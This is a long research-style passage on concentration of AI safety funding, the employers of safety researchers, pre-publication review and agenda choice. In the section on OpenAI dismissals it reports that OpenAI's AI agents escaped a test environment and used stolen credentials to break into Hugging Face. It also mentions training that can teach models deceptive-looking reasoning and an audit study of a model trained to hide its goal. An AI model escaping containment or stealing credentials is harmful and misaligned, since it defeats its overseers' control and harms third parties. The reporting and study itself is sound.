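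Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis each give only half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient would have 65 per cent of the total and the index would be about 4,460. Concentration very likely fell in 2026, but the fall could easily be half as large as in the headline figures.

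The 2025 figures have problems too. They leave out Astralis, which says it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and include $85 million from a Coefficient fund that covers global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, Coefficient's 2025 share would be 67 per cent.

Some money also appears twice in the records, for instance when AISTOF makes grants through Manifund's platform. This has a limited effect on the totals because the funders involved are small. Counting grants in the year when a funder commits the money distorts the totals more. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 includes grants that will pay salaries in 2027 and 2028, so the field will not necessarily spend three times as much this year as last.

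The table counts grant-makers, and counting the people who own the money gives a slightly different picture. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's $1 billion also comes from him and Tuna, they own about 56 per cent of the field's 2026 money. Part-time evaluators from outside Coefficient advise on the grants at SFF and Lightcone Commons, so decisions about Moskovitz's money are less concentrated than its ownership. But Coefficient also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, which gives it influence over money that is not in its row of the table.

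### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and it committed $352 million in August alone. (Its 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's because the two cover different programmes.)

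Even people inside Coefficient Giving did not clearly foresee this. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations that could use the money later. A field that gets half its money from one source can triple in size when that source changes its plans, and it has no protection if that source cuts its funding.

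Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Its leaders increasingly think AI systems powerful enough to transform society could arrive within a few years. They also expect a lot of new philanthropic money and want organisations that are ready to use it. An institute needs time to hire and plan, so on this argument a dollar is worth more to it now than in two years.

The hurry has changed how Coefficient works:

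- It has made most of its largest grants for catastrophic risks, those above $20 million, in 2026.
- A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it.
- It approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.
- It urges its strongest grantees to ask for more. Redwood Research, which pioneered work on control, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

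Requiring fewer approvals should help unusual projects, since each additional approver could reject them. But two colleagues who work together every day and read the same things do not judge projects independently, and if neither finds a project plausible, no one else in the organisation can approve it.

Berger writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and is funding a range of approaches. If so, the field may escape the narrowing that Whitley's theory predicts under a dominant funder. Berger also says he wants to avoid treating grantees almost as subcontractors for Coefficient's own plan. Treating them that way is a temptation because Coefficient increasingly decides which organisations should exist and then recruits founders for them.

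Grantmakers' time is now scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient recruitment post from May 2026, argues that each unfilled grantmaking job usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter who had evaluated applications for SFF found this puzzling and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million.

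Coefficient gave three reasons in its reply. Some grantees want to diversify their funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. Some could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Others are waiting for somebody to have time to reassess them. Only the second reason involves a judgement that the extra work isn't good enough. An agenda can therefore run short of money even under a rich and sympathetic funder, just because nobody has read its application.

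### Coefficient's case for other funders

Coefficient has itself argued that the field relies on it too heavily. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives four reasons for new donors to join:

- **Limits on what its main funder will support.** Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. Some conservative groups that work on AI policy are an example.
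- **The source of the money matters in politics.** A right-of-centre group is more persuasive with right-of-centre funders, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones.
- **Blind spots.** Other funders can make bets that Coefficient has missed.
- **Too little money overall.** Philanthropists spent roughly 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety.

Coefficient admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. AISTOF was already funding such work, and Coefficient caught up in 2025, when it raised its technical giving from $46 million to $157 million. An organisation has little reason to invent its own mistakes, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that a second funder can help even if it is a small fraction of the first one's size.

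Coefficient also claims it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It was looking for donors when it wrote this, which is a reason for some doubt. But the claim is also unflattering, because it implies that the field's main funder regularly leaves much better projects unfunded.

Many of Coefficient's best grantees want to get less than half their income from any one source. A dollar from a new donor can therefore let a grantee accept another from Good Ventures without passing its limit. If every organisation kept to such a rule, the largest funder's share could not exceed 50 per cent. But a group that can't find a second funder would have to stay small, even when the first is willing to pay for it to grow.

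### Resolution: an agenda at full size from the start

In July 2026 Coefficient announced a grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is larger than Coefficient's entire 2025 budget for technical AI safety, and slightly larger than the total that all the other funders in Manifund's table gave that year.

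Resolution aims to develop a mathematical theory of AI alignment, together with rigorous experiments, using AI systems for much of the work. Its founders argue that frontier models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theorists have better ways of checking whether an answer is right than experimenters who try to raise a score. Critics consider alignment theory too slow, and Resolution hopes to speed it up with large amounts of computing power and salaries well above those at universities and nonprofits.

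Resolution says $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient is the only initial funder, but Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results to show.

The best argument for having at least one very large funder is that it can pay for a whole team at once. Agendas that need a full team, like those in Kitcher's example, may never start otherwise. If $1.85 billion came from twenty funders of equal size, each would have about $93 million a year, and none could have made this grant from a single year's budget. The grant also adds people to theory, which was among the agendas with the fewest people in Arb Research's counts.

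The conditions on the $52 million, as Resolution describes them, concern hiring and computing needs, so the organisation could fill its posts and collect the money without making any progress on alignment. Coefficient will have to judge the agenda itself at renewal, or outside researchers will have to examine the results. If Coefficient decides against renewal, very few other funders could take over. Only two of the other twelve expect to give at least $160 million in 2026, and one of them is OpenAI's foundation. The grant does include a small budget for Resolution to fund researchers elsewhere, so a few more people will choose which projects get funded.

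### What happened when funders left

Two past shocks give some idea of how well the field replaces a funder. The more severe was the end of the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other long-term causes. The business collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

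Organisations lost promised money, and some also had to give back what they had already received. Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. This British and American group of charities housed several projects of the effective altruism movement, which urges donors to do the most good per dollar. The Alignment Research Center, a small institute for theoretical research, said it would return $1.25 million.

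Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was the most likely replacement funder, and it invited applications from grantees who had lost FTX money. But it also paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it reconsidered its standards. It had less money too, because shares in Facebook's parent company, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year.

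An estimate of dependence made in good times can be far too low. Suppose an institute with a budget of $1 million expects $400,000 from one funder, and a second funder would normally replace half of that if the first withdrew. The institute's dependence on the first funder is 20 per cent. If the second funder is also in trouble and replaces nothing, dependence rises to 40 per cent. If a bankruptcy court then demands the return of $300,000 that the institute has already spent, the shortfall is 70 per cent of its budget.

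The other shock was smaller. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped supporting several subjects, including the possible welfare of digital minds, wild animal welfare and parts of the rationality community. Tuna and Moskovitz still had plenty of money, but they no longer wanted to give these areas their attention or risk their reputation on them. This shock is closer to what people in AI safety fear, because particular agendas lost support while funding for the rest of the portfolio continued.

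Most of the subjects found other funders. Longview has run a private fund for research on digital minds, and Macroscopic's priorities include the welfare of AI systems. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had to appeal for about $3 million to get through the following year. It survived, and in 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, with Moskovitz among the funders of the first round. Outside AI safety, Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press, in a November 2026 report carried by the news site KSL, that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

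These recoveries are encouraging, but they involved small sums and organisations with well-known, well-connected leaders. People who gave up and took jobs elsewhere are much harder to find. The money would also be harder to replace if Coefficient withdrew from one of its main programmes. If Coefficient had halved its 2025 giving, the other funders would have had to increase theirs by 130 per cent to fill the gap. With the 2026 figures, the same cut would require an increase of 59 per cent, which is more plausible but still a lot to raise at short notice.

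Even a successful grantee can depend heavily on one funder. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, lists the larger donations it has received since 2022 in *Funders*, and $47.8 million of the $50.1 million itemised there came from Coefficient. Its overall reliance on Coefficient is a little lower because it also earns money from contracts. But several of those contracts are with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies whose models it measures, so replacing Coefficient's money with more contract work could make Epoch dependent on the companies it studies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, seems less reliant on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters, although the list doesn't show how evenly the funding is split.

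### Money from the frontier companies

The next large source of funding may be the companies whose models safety researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's work on AI resilience. If Manifund's estimate is right, the foundation already supplies more than an eighth of the field's funding for 2026.

Giving by Anthropic's seven co-founders could far exceed that. The company floated on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. KSL reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the flotation price, about 60 times what all thirteen funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Nobody can force the founders to keep the pledge, and its value moves with the share price. In February, when investors valued the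 company at $380 billion, the pledge was worth about $38 billion.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees may give large sums too. The company matches their equity donations with its own shares, and about half of the employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The company has also set aside 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the flotation price, for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. Independent safety researchers may receive little of this money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company does its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and gives help for workers who lose out to AI as an example of what the fund might provide. The fund will not be an independent grant-maker,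 because Anthropic will own it outright.

Most of the founders' and employees' money will probably go to other causes, such as global health, animal welfare and politics. But suppose donors with Anthropic shares gave $1 billion a year to AI safety, which is less than 1 per cent of the founders' pledge. Added to the 2026 figures, this would have very different effects depending on who chose the grants:

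| Who chooses the grants | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of donors, each choosing alone | 35% | about 1,400 |
| One new grant-maker | 35% each for it and Coefficient | about 2,600 |
| Coefficient | 70% | about 5,100 |

In the last row, the field would return almost to where it was in 2025. This is plausible because Coefficient is the best-known adviser for donors of this kind, and people who have just become rich while working long hours will want advice. Berger, however, has said that he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". The first row is also too optimistic, because colleagues who talk every day will not choose as independently as the calculation assumes.

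### Will company money favour company-friendly agendas?

Critics expect donors with Anthropic shares to pay for research that suits Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that groups that evaluate models, study alignment or design workable rules will be well funded, while MIRI and PauseAI, which want to halt frontier development, will get little. As in Holman and Bruner's model, this can happen without anyone being dishonest. People who believed building frontier models was wrong would mostly not have joined Anthropic.

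Critics make a similar accusation against existing funders. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and refuses to fund her organisation for that reason. Coefficient and Anthropic have close personal connections. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient now also gives away any equity it acquires by investing in AI companies, by default to the Against Malaria Foundation.

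Those steps address the financial motive, but not the possibility that people who have worked together for years agree with one another. A rejected application is weak evidence of either, since funders reject most applications and may have thought PauseAI US ineffective.

Against the critics, Karnofsky argues that it is worth helping companies do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". If he is right, money that favours such work is going where it should, and the critics' real disagreement is with the strategy. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would welcome Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anybody. He also thinks that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without a way to hold the whole industry to account.

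Jaan Tallinn is the most persuasive counterexample. He led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and he still pays for efforts to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. So owning shares in a frontier company does not dictate what a donor supports. However, Tallinn was funding AI safety long before Anthropic existed, and he doesn't work there. An employee who backed a campaign to halt frontier development would be trying to close down their own workplace and the source of most of their wealth. Some may do it, but I would be surprised if many did. The argument depends only on a general tendency.

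Nobody can check the critics' prediction until employees are free to give. Even then, if campaigns for a halt grow more slowly than evaluators after 2027, the reason may be donors' interests, or the campaigns may have had less use for the money. Comparing employees' giving with that of donors who have no stake in the companies, such as those behind Astralis, would help distinguish between these explanations.

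### Grantees' rules

Organisations that evaluate AI companies have the most to lose from taking their money, and METR has become stricter about which donations it accepts. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described a policy that let employees of AI companies donate if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. By March 2026, METR was telling Transformer that it refused money from the companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It now says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, any employee of a frontier AI company.

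The rule has some gaps. METR discloses that it still uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which a company could withdraw. It also accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview's, to which a company employee could give without directing where the money goes. Astralis rules this out for its own funds by refusing donations from major AI companies and their staff.

Other organisations are less strict. Epoch AI takes paid work from AI companies, but insists on editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. In March 2026 Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. The lack of a policy matters more for an evaluator than for a theorist, because an evaluator's reports could affect a company's share price.

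Strict rules about which donors to accept reduce the money an organisation can raise. Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's hiring, because it has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Strict rules also make an organisation more dependent on the remaining philanthropists. If $1 billion a year arrived from people with Anthropic shares, Coefficient would supply about 35 per cent of the money available to a group that accepted gifts from anyone. For a group that refused money from the frontier companies, their staff and the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would still be 62 per cent.

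## Who employs AI safety researchers, and what that does to their choice of work

Companies, universities and governments pay many AI safety researchers out of their own budgets, so grant records cover only part of the field. Frontier companies employ about 15 per cent of technical safety researchers by one count, but their share could be as high as 42 per cent by another. The figures differ mostly because the second count seems to be based on a much broader definition of a safety job.

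### Staff by type of employer

The fullest public count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. The estimates total about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The post groups organisations by subject, but the table groups the technical ones by employer, leaving out three that have closed and the smaller of two entries for Apart Research.

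| Employer | Staff | Share | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 269 | 44% | Apart Research (40), METR (31) |
| Universities | 131 | 21% | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| Frontier companies | 90 | 15% | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30), OpenAI (15) |
| Start-ups | 73 | 12% | Goodfire (29) |
| Government institutes | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

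An academic pointed out in a comment that the post counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many university researchers work on safety without using the label, so the true university figure is probably a good deal higher.

The count is weakest on China. The only Chinese entry on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with ten people. The policy list has four Chinese organisations with 35 people in total, including Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The same commenter suggested looking for missing organisations among Chinese research institutes. The small numbers probably reflect where the author searched more than how many people in China do this work.

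The figures for companies are also doubtful. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading companies in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She counted about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of their workforce, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the forum post.

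The thirteenfold difference in OpenAI's safety headcount comes from different definitions of a safety job, not a few months of hiring. Olson's definition is unknown, but it may include people who ban abusive users or write policy. The 42 per cent comes from replacing the forum post's numbers for those companies with her figure, which puts 378 of 902 people at frontier companies. That share is probably too high, because it applies a broad definition to the companies and a narrow one to everybody else.

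### Where training programmes send people

MATS, the largest training programme for AI safety researchers, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months. In its advertisement for summer 2026, it reported 446 fellows over four years. About 80 per cent of alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups. In an earlier advertisement, MATS said that more than 200 alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations, but it did not say how many were at the companies.

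Seventy-two people replied to the 2024 alumni survey that Richards summarised, 46 per cent of those from the first four programmes. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment, 29 per cent did alignment research independently, and one person worked on making AI more capable. In its own analysis of the survey, MATS listed three alumni in capabilities work, including two whose late replies it left out of the statistics. Two of the three said that at least part of their job at Anthropic was pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities.

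*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a later survey, which had 123 replies in 2025. This survey doesn't show what share of alumni work at companies either. In the most recent cohort, 94 per cent of respondents were at an "AI safety org" and 100 per cent at a "frontier lab", so the two labels must overlap. People with good jobs were also more likely to reply. GovAI, which trains people for policy work, had 74 fellows in 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind and the US Senate among the places its alumni have gone, but doesn't say how many went to each.

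Companies influence these programmes before they hire anyone from them. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120 got offers. After two rounds of screening, the mentors in each research stream ranked its applicants. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead some of the streams. Company staff therefore help decide who enters the field, much as the core members did in Crane's invisible colleges.

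Employers also affect which skills newcomers need. MATS has interviewed people at AI safety organisations to learn how to prepare its fellows for jobs there. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, divides researchers into "connectors", who define new agendas, "iterators", who develop existing ones through experiments, and "amplifiers", who help teams grow. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that employers had mostly wanted iterators, although this was starting to change. Demand for iterators helps the field test its existing agendas but gives newcomers little reason to invent new ones.

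### How company research differs from university research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. They split the credit for joint papers, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper.

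On this basis the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578, but the company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the university papers. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while university researchers did almost all the work on ethics and bias.

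Strauss and colleagues are most worried about research on what happens after release. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and problems, and found them in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The table gives their main counts as rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers.

| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
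|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 5 | 15 | 4 |

The companies did much less work on medicine and misinformation, but they published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Paying customers care a lot about accuracy, so this fits the idea that commercial interests affect the choice of topic. But both groups did very little on flattery, persuasion and addiction, and an employer's interests cannot explain why professors also neglected these topics. Strauss and colleagues suggest that professors lack the data, since only the companies have records of how people use their products.

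The keyword search would miss a paper that described one of these problems in other words. The sample also includes posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but none from the universities' websites. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choices on both commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk, but counting papers cannot distinguish between these very different explanations.

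### Pay and access

Pay affects where researchers work more directly than it affects what they think. The average stipend for a computer science PhD student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Resolution plans to compete on salary, but few other nonprofits can. Anyone recruiting for an agenda that companies do not want therefore has to find people who will accept much less money.

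Pay can also limit what people say after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

Outside researchers can use the companies' public products, but many experiments need deeper access, such as seeing a model's internals, retraining it, or testing a version without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, found that Anthropic reserves deeper access for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". OpenAI reserves it for outside assessors it trusts. Both companies give other safety researchers free credit for their public services, usually up to about $1,000. This is enough for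 many small studies of a model's behaviour, but it doesn't include access to the model's internals.

Joining a company doesn't guarantee resources either, and an employer can shrink a research agenda just by giving computing power to other teams. OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI closed the team that week and moved its work into other research groups.

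Chinese companies provide a partial alternative. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai let anyone download their models, and DeepSeek has also released intermediate versions from training, which are useful for studying how a model changes. A university group can examine these models in full. But finding nothing dangerous in them is weak evidence about a stronger model that only Anthropic's staff can examine this way.

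### Review before publication

A former OpenAI employee anonymously told the magazine Transformer that papers and blog posts had to pass an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. The employee said most comments from outside the research team were about how a result would look rather than whether it was right. The process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", the employee said, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never come out. A former OpenAI researcher also told the magazine that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

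Transformer's article includes no reply from OpenAI. One anonymous account cannot show how common such experiences were, and they may have varied over time. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the magazine that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected this would be harder now.

OpenAI does publish some unflattering results. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, it described a May 2026 report on how it had accidentally graded some released models on their written reasoning during training. Researchers worry about this because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good while behaving badly. OpenAI also said it had sped up its publication of unfinished safety research through a blog it launched in December 2025. The review therefore allows some embarrassing results to be published, but outsiders have no list of what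 it blocks.

Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons. Its publications on extreme risks fell less. The Future of Life Institute lists 13 from 2023, 11 from 2024, 9 from 2025 and 7 from the first five months of 2026. If the company was withholding more of its work, it seems to have at least partly exempted safety research.

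### Google DeepMind and the rise of interpretability

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained the new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists under pragmatic interpretability. Researchers who take this approach start with a specific safety problem, such as detecting a hidden goal, and try lightweight tools on it. One tool is a probe, a simple program that detects a single concept in a network's activity. Another is steering, which changes that activity to push the model towards some behaviour. The researchers then measure whether the tool helps on a test task that stands in for the real problem.

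Google DeepMind's needs as a company may have influenced the choice of work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that its main team on existential risk now focuses "more on landing things in production". Lightweight tools are much easier to add to a product than a complete theory of how a network works.

The team also had a scientific reason for the change, since it had already given sparse coding lower priority after disappointing results. The Shallow Review estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, and the people it names include Anthropic researchers and the philosopher David Chalmers as well as Google DeepMind's own staff. One company's product plans can't easily explain a change that appeals to people with such different employers. I think the results probably mattered more than the company's wishes, but both favoured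 the change, so nobody can be sure.

There is still a case for the older agenda of full reverse engineering. Kidd argued on The Cognitive Revolution that there is still plenty of room for projects that would take people decades, because AI systems may soon do much of the work. If he is right, a team that abandons full reverse engineering because it is slow could be giving it up just as it becomes feasible.

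Researchers also disagree about why interpretability became so popular. Hendrycks attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and to grant-makers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, put more weight on ordinary academic incentives. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they write in a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer. On their account, so many students wanted to study the subject that language processing professors took it up in order to supervise them. Some of those professors complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream venues and rediscover old methods.

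These explanations are compatible. Students may have wanted to study interpretability partly because Anthropic was hiring for it. But Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had already worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI, so the company did not invent the agenda to suit its business. It did give the work far more people and computing power than a university could have.

### The OpenAI dismissals

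In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that followed an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

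The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

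Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the information or published the policy it says they broke. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, but it can also use a vague confidentiality rule against staff it finds inconvenient.

The case is weak evidence that OpenAI suppresses particular agendas, because the three were worried about monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI itself publishes research and has released tests on that subject. The larger risk is to outside checking, because an OpenAI employee who has to help METR with its next investigation now has a reason to say less, even if the company's account is accurate.

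### How companies widen the field

Companies also enable research that nobody else could do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had only an ordinary customer's access to the model, without its internals or training data. The experiment needed people who could train a large model to misbehave and then examine its internals, and its result supports giving outsiders better access.

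Much of this work is public. The Future of Life Institute lists 127 company papers and other research releases, dated from 2023 to May 2026, that are relevant to extreme risks. Anthropic published 46 of them, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none. Anthropic also pays outside fellows to do four months of safety research supervised by its staff.

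One company can support several agendas at once. *Google Deepmind*, from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists separate teams working on interpretability, supervising systems that are hard for people to check, automating alignment research, loss of control, and several other subjects. These teams disagree less than independent groups might, since they share an employer and a published plan, but some have quite different ideas of where the danger comes from.

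People who leave companies also start new groups. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, the theory institute that Hilton now runs. METR began as a project there. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Companies have reasons to underfund theory and independent evaluation, so in these cases company experience has added to the plurality of research agendas. But these founders are easy to notice because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who left a company and then gave up on safety research.

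### Do employers change researchers, or attract the ones who agree?

Companies tend to attract people who already think that working inside them is useful. A Google DeepMind recruitment post says that Google's actions usually affect policy more than the same actions by a smaller company. This appeals to people who want to improve AI companies from within, but not to those who want the companies to stop developing AI. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of very advanced AI, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he sees no compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of effort. Most people in AI safety are more pessimistic, and the most pessimistic would probably find it hard to take a job like his.

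People who stop agreeing with an employer often leave, as Leike and Kokotajlo did. Myers found that biologists rarely change direction for money, which also suggests that researchers' agendas match their employers' because of selection. However, programmers can change topics more easily than biologists can.

There is less evidence that employers change the people they hire, but it is more direct. The former OpenAI employee described colleagues avoiding projects they expected the reviewers to block. Nanda's team changed its approach while working for the same company, so hiring cannot explain the change, though the team also had scientific reasons for it.

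I think selection better explains which agendas researchers pursue, and that employers have more direct influence over which results they publish and how soon their work has to be useful. Selection alone can narrow a field, as it does in Holman and Bruner's model.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If companies mostly select people who already agree with them, the field needs other employers with different views and comparable salaries. If companies mostly change people after hiring them, contracts that protect the right to publish and to talk to evaluators would help more.

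MATS could test part of this. Its mentors rank their applicants, so those who barely got a place should be similar to those who barely missed one. Researchers could follow both groups for a few years and compare company-led streams with the others. If people who barely got into a company-led stream ended up working on that company's agendas more often than those who barely missed, the training would probably be responsible. With about 120 places in each round, the study would need several years of data.

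### Unpublished work

Nearly all these records draw on public information, such as a paper, a staff page or a resignation. Even the forum post's estimates of company team sizes are based partly on published research. A company that does safety work in secret therefore appears to have fewer researchers than it has, as well as fewer papers. Z.ai has no papers in the Future of Life Institute's list, but it told the institute that it has formal procedures for managing risks from its own use of its models and an unpublished plan for keeping advanced AI under control.

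Secrecy can also make a company look more devoted to safety than it is. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* classified 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles, so it covered only published work. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 projects to make its models more capable. It publishes 15 of the safety projects, because they help its reputation, but only 15 of the others, because it wants to keep the rest from competitors. Safety would then make up half of its publications but only a fifth of its projects.

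An outside auditor could count the papers that companies finished and then withheld, without revealing their contents. This count would be very useful, but it would miss the projects that the former OpenAI employee described, which researchers never start because they expect the reviewers to say no.

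## What interviews, surveys and fieldwork show about agreement and dissent

AI safety researchers' papers and jobs give little indication of how much they agree. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that these researchers belong to one community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Interviews and surveys have found wide disagreement within that community about what is likely to go wrong and which research would help.

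### One community

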